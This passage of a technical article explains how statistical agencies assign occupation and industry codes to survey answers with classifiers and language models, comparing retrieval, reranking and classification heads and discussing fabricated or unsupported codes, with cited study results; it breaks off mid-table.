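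The team compared six families of models, from simple word counts to large language models. These included two kinds of smaller neural classifier, fastText and BERT-type models. FastText turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists and computes a probability for each code from the average, so it mostly ignores word order. BERT-type models are pretrained on a large body of text and process all the words together, so "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" and "bank clerk". They are usually more accurate but need more computing power and careful tuning. Barragán and colleagues chose fastText, partly on Insee's advice. They hypothesized that the advantage of BERT-type models would shrink on descriptions of one to ten words.

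Trained on about 420,000 coded descriptions, CodIA correctly coded 63 percent of some 1,000 test records that experts had checked. It did badly on rare classes and failed on activities that appear in the official notes but hardly ever in the training data. The team therefore added the notes to the training data, replaced words with synonyms, and had large language models write more descriptions for each class. This enlarged the training set to 2.5 million examples and raised accuracy to 69 percent. The gain was larger on a harder test that included questions the public had sent to the office's classification experts, where accuracy rose from 41 to 53 percent.

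CodIA can also return every code above a threshold and leave the choice to a person. With a very low threshold, it returns about eight codes per description, and the right one is among them about 85 percent of the time.

### Data unlike the training data

All these systems do best on answers like those used to develop them. Gillman and Appel report an extreme case from the early 1990s. The Census Bureau trained a company's prototype industry coder on about 132,000 forms from the 1980 census, then tested it on records from a survey conducted by trained interviewers. With its threshold set so that 85 percent of its codes would be correct, the program coded only 32 of the 116,658 survey records, but 40 percent of a sample from the 1990 census. People had filled in the census forms themselves, often carelessly, while interviewers knew how to get complete answers. A version trained on the interview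 records still worked on census forms, coding 42 percent of the 1990 sample.

In that case the Bureau noticed the problem because it had reference codes for the new records. Agencies that carry an old threshold over to new data may not notice. Wan, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Coding of Job Descriptions From a General Population Study*, tested three programs on 36,175 jobs from AsiaLymph, a cancer study in eastern Asia, after translators had put the descriptions into English. The programs matched the reference codes at four digits on 17.7 percent (labourR), 20.3 percent (AUTONOC) and 26.0 percent (CASCOT) of the jobs. Two human coders had agreed on about 51 percent. Here is what different thresholds would have done for CASCOT:

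| Threshold | Coding rate | Matches reference code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 26.0% |
| 40 | 66.3% | 28.7% |
| 60 | 43.1% | 34.9% |
| 80 | 22.2% | 43.2% |

In the university's own test, 80 percent of codes with a score above 40 had matched, but the match rate was much lower here. Higher scores still went with more matches, yet even at a score of 80, more than half of the codes differed from the reference.

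The test put the programs at a disadvantage in other ways. They used little more than job titles, while the human coders also had tasks, industry, products and the person's whole work history. Only 72 percent of the reference codes had full four-digit detail. The rest were broader codes padded with zeros, such as 6110 for crop growers in general, and none of the programs matched any of the 2,551 records with that code. If CASCOT could match none of the padded codes, its result on the remaining records would be about 36 percent, still well below human agreement.

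Results from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of people over 50, are more encouraging. In *Feasibility and Reliability of Automated Coding of Occupation*, Helppie-McFall and Sonnega (2018) ran the study's records through NIOCCS, an autocoder from the U.S. National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. NIOCCS coded 60 to 72 percent of the records, and a professional coder coded 95 to 100 percent. Where both assigned a detailed code, kappa was between 0.62 and 0.69, but these were the easier records. Among 14,947 jobs from a mail survey of the study's participants, both coded the occupation in 10,299 cases and agreed on 68 percent of them, so NIOCCS matched the professional coder on only about 47 percent of all the jobs.

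NIOCCS also works best with answers of one to three words and accepts no more than 250 characters, so the researchers had to abandon a test on 2010 interviews in which interviewers had written long descriptions of the employer's business. Helppie-McFall and Sonnega cite research finding that asking for shorter answers raises the coding rate but makes the codes less reliable.

A score is more useful if its developers have checked it against similar data. The National Cancer Institute's *Standardized Occupation Coding for Computer-assisted Epidemiological Research* describes SOCcer, which combines separate classifiers for different parts of a job description. In a test on 11,943 jobs from a kidney cancer study, version 2 matched an expert's six-digit SOC code 50 percent of the time and the two-digit code 73 percent of the time. Records with a score of 0.50 matched the expert 51 percent of the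 time, and those with a score of 0.75 matched 70 percent of the time. The institute recommends expert review for scores below 0.3 and for records whose two best codes score within 0.1 of each other. According to its website, a development version with overoptimistic scores replaced version 2 under the same name at some point between 2019 and 2023, and users must rerun their data to find out which one they had.

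UK Biobank, a large British health study, supplies the CASCOT score with each job code and lets researchers set their own threshold. CASCOT coded 99.8 percent of the study's usable free-text job descriptions, but only 64 percent scored 50 or more, according to UK Biobank's *Methods used to derive job codes from free-text job descriptions* (2013). An agency that publishes one official table has to choose the threshold itself.

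### Where the older systems are still the better choice

An agency can train its own classifier if it has many coded answers from the same survey, in the current edition of the classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had 1.3 million such records, and a language model would have to beat the Bureau's 75.0 or 78.6 percent on those reports, not the 26 percent that CASCOT reached on translated job histories. A model that easily outperforms an off-the-shelf program on unfamiliar data may still do worse than a classifier trained on the agency's own records.

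Trained classifiers cannot produce a code outside their list. A fixed version also gives the same answer the same code every time, so an agency that finds a systematic mistake can correct it in all the affected records at once. FastText can run on the agency's own computers, which keeps the answers confidential. Barragán and colleagues retrained CodIA on a laptop in less than ten minutes. A plain dictionary is hard to improve on for short, common titles such as "taxi driver", and it leaves fewer records to code with a slower or more expensive method.

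These advantages depend on coded examples, which are lacking when the classification changes. Measure expected that the move to new editions of the SOC and the injury codes could force the Bureau to return to manual coding until clerks had coded enough new records to retrain its software.

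## Ways to make a language model assign a code

A language model can start assigning codes to answers without the coded examples needed to train a classifier. But the agency still has to decide which codes the model can choose from, and developers do this in four main ways.

| Design | Codes on offer | What the agency must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Open generation | Anything the model can write | An instruction |
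| Retrieval, then a choice | The codes that a search finds for each answer, usually 5 to 30 | The classification's texts in searchable form |
| List fixed by an official rule | The few codes that the rule allows for the record | The rule, and whatever it requires about each record |
| Classification head | Every code in the training data | A large stock of coded answers |

Rossow and colleagues give "Retail Sale of Meat Products" as an example of an entry that is too vague for a four-digit ISIC code. The code is 4721 (retail sale of food in specialized stores) if the seller runs a butcher's shop, 4711 (non-specialized stores that sell mainly food, drink or tobacco) if the seller runs a grocery that also stocks meat, and 4781 if the seller has a market stall. In the Zambian data, the interviewers, the agency's experts and the language models all gave vague answers like this one different codes,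 more or less arbitrarily.

### Open generation

In open generation, the developer gives the model the respondent's answer, names the classification and asks for a code, which the model writes from memory. This takes minutes to set up because there is no index to prepare and nothing to train.

In open generation, a model can confuse classifications because its training text contained many of them, often with similar numbers. In NACE, the class for butcher's shops is 47.22. In ISIC, 4722 is the retail sale of beverages. A model that mixed up the two lists could code a butcher's shop as a beverage retailer, and a program that only checks whether a code exists would accept it. The model can also invent codes. Insee reports that this happens very often and considers the 732 codes of its French list too many for reliable open generation.

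*A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* (2025) compared how well models recall occupation codes and titles with how well they recognise them. Accuracy depended significantly on the model, how detailed the code was, and whether the model had to produce a title or a code. A developer can therefore ask the model for a description, such as "shop that specialises in meat", and use a search program to find the matching code.

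Another variant is to paste the whole classification into the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) considered this and plain open generation for ClassifAI, but both gave worse results than retrieval, according to method notes from Data Science Campus, the ONS unit that built the prototype. That finding covers one task and Gemini-Pro, a Google model now several generations old, so it is worth testing again. A full codebook also makes every request longer and usually more expensive.

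Open generation is still useful as a baseline. If a more elaborate system can't outperform it on the agency's own records, the added complexity isn't justified.

### Searching for candidates

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches the classification's texts for entries that resemble the respondent's answer, then gives the best matches to the language model as a list of candidates.

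ClassifAI matches survey answers to a list of business activities, each with a code from the British SIC. MiniLM, a small model of the BERT type, turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It only has to do this once. When a survey answer arrives, MiniLM turns the description of the company's activity, the job title and the job description into an embedding, and ClassifAI looks for the entries with the nearest embeddings.

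A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b, it is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The invented example below uses only two numbers per text, one for how much the text is about selling and one for how much it is about meat. Every list has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers.

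| Text | Selling | Meat | Similarity to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: retail sale of meat products | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| 4721: food in specialized stores | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 1010: processing and preserving of meat | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4711: non-specialized stores, mainly food | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

A list of the two best matches would contain the butcher's shop and a meat factory, but not the grocery. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers (3,072 in the Zambian system), none with such a plain meaning, but the problem is the same. The grocery code can be right for somebody who sells meat even if the code's description never mentions meat.

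Developers therefore use longer lists. Rossow and colleagues retrieved 20 candidates, which included the expert's code for 90.6 percent of occupation records and 88.1 percent of industry records. Codes for jobs and industries "not elsewhere classified" (n.e.c.), which have thin definitions, often failed to reach the top 20, so their program now adds the most similar n.e.c. code whenever the search misses it.

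Embeddings also pick up differences that shouldn't affect the code. German job titles usually have a male and a female form, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" for an author. Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter found in *Mind the Gap* that switching between the two forms changed the five best matches in 54 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. An agency can easily test for this by running the same answers in both forms.

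### Reranking

ClassifAI passes its search results straight to the language model that chooses the code. Other systems first rerank the results, using a slower and more accurate method to reorder the candidates and drop most of them. They do this because language models tend to do worse as the prompt gets longer and tend to favour options near the beginning or end of a list.

Langezaal and colleagues measured the effect of reranking. They split the ISCO-88 index into 523 texts, one for each occupational group, with its title, definition, tasks, example jobs and exclusions. For each job in the AsiaLymph study, a search retrieved the 30 nearest texts. Qwen3-14B, a language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card, then chose and ranked the best five. Its prompt included rules that human coders follow.

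| | Reference code in the top 30 | In the top five | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 87.8% | 65.1% | 34.5% |
| After reranking | | 69.4% | 41.4% |

Reranking improved the order, but for about 18 percent of the jobs it dropped the reference code, which was among the 30 candidates but not among the five that the reranker kept. The same model then chose one code from the five. The system repeated the reranking and the choice five times for each job and took the most frequent result, which was right for 42.6 percent of the jobs. The reranker's first choice was already right for 41.4 percent, so the final step added little.

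Rules in the prompt can help only if the respondent's answer contains the facts needed to apply them. ISCO-88 separates bookkeepers (3433) from accounting and bookkeeping clerks (4121) by skill level, which people seldom mention when they describe their jobs. Even with the rules, the system gave the right code to only 2.3 percent of the bookkeepers and most often chose 4121 instead. Rules can't settle the meat seller's code either, because the answer doesn't say whether the shop also sells soap and bread.

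### The prompt and the output

The prompt for the final choice usually contains a description of the task, the coding rules, the candidates with their definitions, the respondent's answer and the required output format. Rossow and colleagues also include the wording of the survey questions and 11 coded records, each with an explanation of the code. They chose records that models had got wrong in early tests, often because the models assumed conditions typical of richer countries. For example, models often mistook chicken sellers for fast-food chain workers.

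The solved record for the chicken seller has the industry code 4781, with the explanation that informal trade is common in Zambia, so the seller probably has a stall. A model that followed this example would probably give the meat seller 4781 as well, which is neither of the two codes in dispute. As a house rule this makes sense for Zambia and gives identical answers the same code, but it also codes every butcher who gives this answer as a stallholder. Reusing a prompt from another country carries over assumptions of this kind.

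Developers usually ask for the result in JSON, a text format with named fields that another program can read. A candidate list in the prompt doesn't prevent the model from writing a code that isn't on the list, because the model still writes the result token by token. In Insee's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025), a program checks every response, first for the format and then for invented codes. Some software prevents invented codes by allowing, at each step, only tokens that continue a listed code.

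ClassifAI's output has five fields:

- whether the answer is codable
- the chosen code, at either two or five digits
- a follow-up question, if the answer isn't codable
- the candidates, each with an estimate of how likely it is
- the reason for the choice

The Zambian prompt requires a four-digit code every time, so a butcher and a grocer who both answer "retail sale of meat products" get the same code, which is wrong for at least one of them. For the same answer, ClassifAI can return "uncodable", with 4711 and 4721 as candidates and a question about what else the shop sells. ONS had not yet evaluated the quality of ClassifAI's questions or reasons when it released the prototype.

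If a model uses an "uncodable" option too readily, it sends clerks answers that are easy to code. Models differ in how often they use the option, so an agency that changes models has to check the rate again.

### What ClassifAI gained

ONS tested ClassifAI on thousands of labour survey answers from October 2023 to March 2024 and compared it with a logistic regression, the kind of model the Census Bureau used in its earlier autocoder. *ClassifAI*, the Data Science Campus article that announced the prototype, reports a "marginal improvement" in agreement with clerical coders but gives no figures. In its slides for the United Nations, ONS put the gains at 5 percentage points for two-digit codes and 11 points for five-digit codes.

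These descriptions are hard to reconcile. A gain of 11 points on thousands of answers is far too large to be sampling error, and most agencies would not call it marginal. The comparison covered only answers the clerks could code, so it doesn't show whether ClassifAI returns "uncodable" when it should, which is the main thing it offers that a logistic regression doesn't.

ONS has since built on the prototype. According to ONS's *Survey Assist*, an entry in the British government's register of algorithmic tools, the new system first checks whether an answer matches an industry code directly. For example, "Primary School" does, but "School" doesn't. The system uses retrieval and a language model only for answers that don't match.

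### Finding the weak step

The accuracy of a retrieval system is the product of two shares:

accuracy = share of records with the right code on the list × share of those for which the model picks it

Insee tested retrieval on 28,499 difficult business descriptions, with a search supplying five candidate codes for each and the model choosing among them. The right code was on the list for 83.5 percent of the descriptions, and the model picked it in 78.1 percent of those cases, so about 65 percent were coded correctly overall. Even a model that always chose correctly could not have exceeded 83.5 percent. Longer lists didn't help, because they included the right code more often but the model picked it less often. Insee concluded that it needed a better search.

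Calculating the share of candidate lists that include the right code doesn't require a language model, so an agency can do it as a first test. If too many lists lack the right code, a stronger model won't fix the problem.

Changing the text that represents each category can improve the search. A developer can embed only the official title, or add the definition, the explanatory notes and sample job titles. The title of 4721 refers to food, but its explanatory note lists meat and meat products among the things such shops sell, so including the note gives the search much more to match.

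The best evidence on these choices comes from *Between the Embedding and the Prompt* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2026), which reports 119 experiments on German survey data. The experiments varied the text for each occupation, the embedding model, the language model and the prompt. Changing the text moved the accuracy of the search by 8 to 23 percentage points and that of the final code by 11 to 21. Differences that large can determine whether a system is usable, and improving the text doesn't require a new model. The effect of the prompt depended on the language model, so a prompt that works well with one model may not work well with another.

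The same experiments show the limits of design. About three quarters of the variation in the results came from differences between respondents' descriptions of their work (an intraclass correlation of 0.76). Some descriptions are so clear that nearly every set-up codes them correctly, and others are so vague that nearly every set-up fails. Better design mainly helps with the descriptions in between, which do not include the meat seller's.

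### Walking through the classification

A search that treats the classification as a flat list of texts ignores its structure. Insee is experimenting with using that structure through agents, which are language models that work in several steps and use tools. *An Agent-Based LLM Framework for Automatic Labeling in Hierarchical Statistical Nomenclatures* (2026) describes the system, GRAAL. It stores the classification as a graph, a network of codes whose links show which codes belong under others or are related in meaning. One agent moves through the graph step by step to find relevant codes. A retrieval component supplies information from the graph, and another agent judges how well the codes fit and gives a confidence score.

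For the meat seller, such an agent could go from trade (section G) to retail trade (division 47). It would then have to choose between group 471 (non-specialized stores), group 472 (food, drink and tobacco in specialized stores) and group 478 (stalls and markets), but nothing in the answer indicates which is right. A reviewer could see from the recorded path where the information ran out. The system could also stop at 47, which is correct at two digits.

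In a top-down walk, a wrong turn near the top makes every later step wrong. If the agent is right 95 percent of the time at each of four levels and can't go back, it reaches the right class only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Links between related codes in different branches may help by letting the agent cross over. Each step also takes at least one more request to the model, so the method is slower and more expensive than a single choice from a list.

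Insee presents GRAAL as exploratory, and no scores have been published that would allow a comparison with ordinary retrieval. The main argument for it so far is that its paths can be traced, which matters to an agency that must explain its codes. Insee has made the source code public, and its *GRAAL* entry in the French government's software catalogue describes the tool as a module for assigning NACE codes.

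### A list fixed by an official rule

An agency doesn't need a search when it already has information that narrows the choice. The main case is a revised classification, where an official table shows which new codes can replace each old one. A record's old code determines its candidate list, and the language model reads the official notes for those few codes and picks one. Insee used this method to move its business register to the new NACE, and it did better than retrieval on the same records.

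The list is short and always follows the official rules, and the agency can explain why each code is on it. But the method works only for records that already have a code. A new answer to a labour survey has none, so the method couldn't code the meat seller. Insee notes that the method isn't a classifier, because it depends on prior knowledge.

If the meat seller were a registered business with the old code 4721, the list would contain only the successors of 4721. That would settle the question, but only because somebody had already answered it when the business was first registered. If that person had guessed, the new code would rest on that guess. The model could choose a general grocery code only if the table listed one as a successor of 4721.

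### A classification head

A classification head replaces the last layer of a language model, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that scores every code in the classification. The rest of the model still processes the text, but it no longer writes anything. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of code k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all codes

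Suppose the head gives the meat seller a score of 2.0 for 4721, 1.5 for 4711 and 0.5 for 4781, and scores every other code too low to matter. The values of e^(score) are 7.4, 4.5 and 1.6, which makes the probabilities 55, 33 and 12 percent, so the system returns 4721. Like any trained classifier, it can't return an invented code or a NACE number.

The classification head learns from answers that clerks have already coded. The developer can train only this new layer, which is quick, or adjust the whole model as well, which needs more computing power. If clerks coded vague answers about selling meat to 4721 slightly more often than to 4711, the head will give 4721 a slightly higher probability. Because the two probabilities are close, the agency can identify such cases and send them to a clerk. The model will always assign a code unless the developer adds an "uncodable" category with its own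 examples or sets a minimum probability for assigning a code.

Codes that never occur in the training data are also a problem. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) predicted people's next jobs from their work histories by training a logistic regression on a language model's embeddings, which is close to training only the head. The regression couldn't predict occupations missing from the training data, so the researchers had to drop those cases from the test. This limits the design's usefulness for classifications with hundreds of codes, many of them rare.

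Where there are plenty of coded records, however, a classification head is a good choice. The Census Bureau chose one for its newest autocoder. Singapore's Department of Statistics uses a related method, in which a language model summarises the job description and a classifier based on embeddings assigns the code. Rossow and colleagues report that this did better than asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the code directly.

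A classification head also takes little compute to run, because it calculates all the probabilities in one pass and doesn't have to write out a code or a reason. But when the classification changes, it needs newly coded examples, as older classifiers do. Methods that work from the official texts can provide these examples, and Insee has already used a language model with a rule-based list to produce training codes for its new classifier.

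## Codes that do not exist and codes the answer does not support

A language model can assign a bad code in two ways, and they need different checks. A fabricated code, such as 6315 in ISCO-08, doesn't exist in the edition of the classification in use. An unsupported code exists, but nothing in the respondent's answer justifies it. An example is 4781 (stalls and markets) for somebody who wrote only "retail sale of meat products". A program can find every fabricated code by comparing the output with the official list, but somebody has to read the answer to find an unsupported one. An unsupported code may be right, if the meat seller does have a stall, but the agency can't tell from the record.

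### Why a model writes codes that do not exist

In open generation, the model continues a familiar pattern of digits without looking up the code. Its training text contains many numbers that begin with "631", so any of several digits could plausibly come next, and the result has the form of a code even if no such code exists.

In October 2024, *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* tested how much of a classification seven models could reproduce from memory. The classification was O\*NET-SOC, an extended version of the American SOC with eight-digit codes for 1,016 occupations. In one task, the model got an official title, such as "Data Scientists", and had to write the code (15-2051.00). In another, it had to pick the code from five options, two of them from the same broad group as the right one. The researchers also gave the model codes and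 asked for the titles.

| Model | Writes the code for a title | Picks the code from five | Writes the title for a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 93.9% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.4% | 88.9% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5% | 89.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 38.1% | 68.3% | 16.6% |
| Mistral Small | 21.9% | 48.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0% | 36.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.7% | 58.5% | 1.2% |

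Every model did better when given options to choose from, and every model got the first two digits right more often than the whole code. Gemini 1.5 Flash got the first two digits right 73 percent of the time. A typical wrong code therefore starts with the right two digits. The last column matters for catching bad codes by asking the model what they mean, because Mistral Small wrote the right code for about a fifth of the titles but could hardly ever name the occupation for a given code.

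These models are now several generations old, and current ones may have memorized much more. But the test gave them official titles, which are far easier to code than an answer like "I look after the books for a shop". It also scored only exact matches, so it doesn't distinguish fabricated codes from real codes for other occupations.

Dong and Quan (2026), in *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing*, found fabricated codes when they tried to code businesses for insurers. They gave DeepSeek-R1 32B, an open model they could run on their own computers, descriptions of 2,372 businesses with confirmed NAICS codes and asked for the three most probable codes. Some answers were sectors that NAICS doesn't have, such as 17, 59 and 70. Dong and Quan don't report how often this happened. The model's first choice was right for 23 percent of the businesses at two digits and 3 percent at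 six.

All three numbers exist in the older American SIC, where they stand for special trade contractors, miscellaneous retail and hotels. The model may have mixed up the two lists, but the match is weak evidence of that because most two-digit numbers are codes in some industry list. ISIC Rev. 4 alone uses 88 of the 99 possible numbers, so three numbers picked at random would all be ISIC divisions about 70 percent of the time. Dong and Quan found another cause in the model's written reasoning, which often repeated itself about the order of the codes and the number of digits.

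The evidence that models mix editions is clearer. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to assign SOC codes to people from their online profile descriptions. Some of the codes were not in the current list, in part because they came from an older version of O\*NET, and the researchers corrected them by hand. This mixing is hard to train away because codes in the training text often appear without their edition.

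### The medical test

The most detailed figures on fabricated codes come from medicine. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. These models are much newer than those in the SOC test. Each of the three had to find clinical phrases in hospital discharge summaries and give each phrase a code from SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with several hundred thousand codes.

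Without retrieval, 11 to 19 percent of all the codes the models issued did not exist in the American release then in force. Among distinct codes, 18 to 54 percent were invalid, meaning they broke the numbering rules and could never have existed. The second range is higher because real codes recur and fabricated ones mostly don't. If a model issues ten real codes nine times each and ten different fabricated codes once each, 10 percent of the codes issued are fabricated, but 50 percent of the distinct codes are. An agency that wants to know how many records are affected needs the percentage of all codes issued.

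Most of the fabricated codes in the test appeared only once or a few times, so a list of known bad codes would catch few of them. The models also fabricated codes for common concepts almost as readily as for rare ones (the correlation with frequency was −0.04), so an agency coding survey responses can't limit its checks to rare occupations.

On average, the share of codes that did not exist was slightly higher when the researchers told the models which phrases to code (14 to 19 percent) than when the models picked the phrases themselves (11 to 19 percent). This may be because a model that picks its own phrases can skip the ones it has no code for. Survey coding is closer to the harder task of coding given phrases, since the agency supplies every record and wants a code for each.

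The percentages don't carry over to occupation and industry coding. SNOMED codes are long and end in a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits and exposes most slips. In most of the tests, the check digit was wrong in over 99 percent of the invalid codes. ISCO and ISIC codes are short and have no check digit, so a slip can produce another real code. ISCO-08 has 436 four-digit codes in 130 three-digit groups. If a model gets the first three digits right and guesses the last, it produces a real code about a third of the time (436 ÷ 1,300). If that code is the wrong one, checking it against the list of valid codes won't reveal the error.

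### Looking codes up

The simplest remedy is to look up every code in the official file and reject any that aren't there. This catches all fabricated codes and takes almost no effort.

When a response is rejected, many systems ask the model again until it returns something acceptable. The system built by Langezaal and colleagues does this when a response contains several codes or lacks a field. Asking again is sensible for formatting errors, but it can do harm when the model has fabricated a code. A model that wrote the nonexistent code 6315 because it had no good idea of the right one may write 6112 (tree and shrub crop growers) on the second attempt, which passes the check. The agency then has a real code that the answer does not support, and no record that the model first made one up. It is safer to store the first response and send the record to a person, or at least flag it.

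A lookup also can't detect codes that have changed their meaning. When the ILO revised ISCO, it gave some old numbers to different occupations. The table below combines health codes from the 1988 and 2008 editions. The 1988 codes come from *Assessing human resources for health* and from ISER's *Hierarchical Structure of ISCO88 (COM)*, which lists the European version of that edition. The 2008 codes come from SMART Base's *International Standard Classification of Occupations 2008*, a code list for health software.

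| Code | 1988 edition | 2008 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2221 | Medical doctors | Nursing professionals |
| 2222 | Dentists | Midwifery professionals |
| 2224 | Pharmacists | (no such code) |
| 2230 | Nursing and midwifery professionals | Traditional and complementary medicine professionals |

If a model gives a doctor the 1988 code, 2221, and the agency uses the 2008 edition, the code passes the lookup but the doctor is counted as a nurse. A nurse given the 1988 code is counted as a practitioner of traditional medicine. Two-digit counts are unaffected, because all of these codes belong to group 22, health professionals, in both editions. The error appears only in the detailed tables, which a health ministry would use to count its doctors and nurses.

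Medical coding has the same problem. Born and colleagues found that about 4 to 5 percent of the distinct codes were real but withdrawn. The models also gave codes from national and company extensions of SNOMED, including those of Britain's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a list of laboratory tests, despite the instruction to use SNOMED. Some of those were correct LOINC codes for the phrase.

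### Restricting the output

Software that lets the model write only listed codes rules out fabricated ones, as a classification head does.

Restricting the output to valid codes prevents nonexistent ones, but the model may still be working from the wrong list. Suppose a model remembers 2224, the 1988 code for pharmacists. If the agency relies on a lookup, the software rejects 2224 and alerts the agency to the error. If the agency restricts the output instead, a model that has already written "222" can only add 1 or 2, so the pharmacist is coded as a nurse or a midwife and no check fails. The model should therefore also be given a list of titles to read, and "uncodable" should be one of the permitted outputs. Where the software exposes the model's probabilities, a developer can also record how much probability the restriction removed, because a model that gave a forbidden digit a high probability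 is probably working from the wrong list.

### What retrieval leaves

Retrieval avoids many problems with editions, because the candidates come from the agency's own file and the model reads the current title beside each code. In the medical test, retrieval nearly eliminated fabricated codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each. The program should still check that the chosen code was among the candidates for that record, which is stricter than checking that the code exists.

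With retrieval, the models fabricated fewer codes, but only 16 to 20 percent of their results were correct, compared with 68 to 72 percent when they extracted phrases and wrote the codes from memory. Retrieval made the model choose among the five official names closest to each phrase, and many of the phrases in such notes are abbreviations like "MCV", which may not resemble any official name. Born and colleagues built the reference codes largely with their own company's software, which makes their comparison between that software and the language models unfair but doesn't explain such a large drop within the same models. On another measure, which compares the stretches of text that received each code, retrieval did somewhat better than memory, although all the models scored below 15 percent.

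Dong and Quan also got mixed results when they added passages from the NAICS manual to the prompt. The share of correct first choices rose from 3 to 25 percent at six digits and from 8 to 30 percent at four. At two digits it fell from 23 to 17 percent, because the detailed passages led the model to answer with six-digit codes when the prompt asked for two. Dong and Quan counted such answers as wrong, although an agency could shorten 522110 to 52.

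When the candidate list lacks the right code, every code on it is real but wrong, which leads directly to unsupported codes. This happened for 12 percent of the jobs in the AsiaLymph test. The search missed some categories more than others, and it often missed administrative associate professionals not elsewhere classified (3439 in ISCO-88), who made up nearly 5 percent of the jobs. The system coded 1.5 percent of these jobs correctly and often coded the others as various kinds of department manager.

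### Precise codes for vague answers

Retrieval and restricted output both ensure that a code exists, but neither prevents the model from assigning a more detailed code than the respondent's answer supports.

In AsiaLymph, the reference coders had given about 2,550 people the padded code 6110, for crop growers in general. Langezaal and colleagues' system matched the reference for 3.9 percent of these jobs. It assigned 47 percent to 6111, field crop and vegetable growers, adding a detail the coders had left out. It assigned another 17 percent to 9211, farm labourers, which also changes the person's position on the farm.

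Some of the 6111 codes may be correct. Langezaal and colleagues note that coders sometimes stop at three digits to save time, when a study doesn't need the fourth. The model also made the opposite mistake. It gave 42 percent of the agricultural and industrial machinery mechanics (7233) the broader code 7230, and 29 percent of the car, taxi and van drivers (8322) the broader code 8320. The model is poor at matching the detail of a code to the detail in the answer.

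In other cases the classification requires a fact that people rarely give. ISCO-88 separates directors and chief executives (1210) from the general managers of small firms by company size. The system matched the reference code for only 2.3 percent of the directors and mostly coded them as managers of small firms, for example in trade or manufacturing. Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the human coders looked up employers online or followed a rule to code a "boss" as 1210 unless there was evidence against it. If they followed such a rule, the answer supports neither code, and the two codes reflect different assumptions. A mismatch with the reference code is therefore a poor measure of unsupported codes.

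Prompts often make the problem worse by requiring a code for every record. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025), a study of job changes in American online résumés, used a prompt that allows "a best or random guess" when no suitable code is available. The output has fields for student and other non-occupational roles and for people with several roles, but none to mark a guess. Users of the data therefore can't tell random codes from the rest, and a random code can create a career change that never happened. One of the prompt's worked examples codes "Summer research intern, Columbia University" as a social science research assistant, although nothing in the entry mentions social science.

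In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which sorts German answers about why people take part in surveys, the prompt instructs the model to make its best guess in difficult cases to keep missing values to a minimum. But agencies can at least see missing values, and they have established methods for dealing with them.

Models can be reasonably good at withholding a code when the prompt lets them. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to answer "NA" if a profile contained too little information. Two of the researchers checked 200 profiles, of which only 66 had an identifiable occupation. If an objection from either researcher counts as an error, the model was right about whether there was an occupation to code in 93 percent of the profiles, and 85 percent of the 66 codes were reasonable. But noticing that a profile mentions no job is easier than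 noticing that an answer is too vague to code. "Retail sale of meat products", for example, looks like a complete answer until someone reads the definitions.

### Reasons that make a wrong code convincing

Many systems ask the model to explain its choice so that a clerk can check the code quickly. Langezaal and colleagues warn that the model writes these explanations after the fact and that they may not reflect how it chose the code. An explanation can include invented steps that sound right, and inexperienced coders are the most likely to accept them. Langezaal and colleagues did not measure this risk.

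A model might justify its code for the meat seller by writing, "The respondent sells meat from a market stall, so 4781 applies." The reasoning is sound, but the stall is invented, and a clerk who reads the justification before the answer may not notice that the answer mentions no stall. If the model instead writes, "The answer does not say where the meat is sold; stalls are common in this area, so 4781 is assumed," the code is the same, but the clerk can see the assumption and reject it.

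*The Code Says 999999*, a chapter of an online book on using language models with survey data, describes a similar difficulty in correcting industry codes that businesses have reported themselves. In its example, a respondent enters 999999 and writes "I fix toilets and sinks in people's houses", and a model proposes 238220, the code for plumbing contractors, which the answer supports. Nobody can read 200,000 such corrections, so the chapter recommends keeping the evidence for each one and having two models code every record independently. Where the models disagree, the answer is probably ambiguous.

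Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, as clerks can. Both may give the meat seller 4721 because they associate meat with butchers, and the record will then appear settled.

### Tests an agency can run

The agency can count fabricated codes exactly, since the lookup runs on every record. It should count them in the model's first responses, before any retry or restriction, because a sudden rise after a change of model or prompt is a useful warning even if no fabricated code reaches the final file.

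To test whether a model uses codes from an old edition, a program can compare the old and new editions and list every code whose title has changed. The agency then writes a few unmistakable answers for each occupation affected ("dentist in private practice", "pharmacist in a chemist's shop") and has the model code them. Any code that fits the answer under its old title but not its new one shows that the model is using codes memorized in training. In production, the model can give the title along with the code, and a program can reject pairs that don't match the official file. This catches an outdated pair such as "2221, medical doctors" but misses a valid pair assigned to the wrong person.

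Deleting information is a cheap way to test for unsupported detail. The agency takes answers that clearly settle the code, removes the words that settle it, and codes them again:

| Answer | Code that the answer supports |
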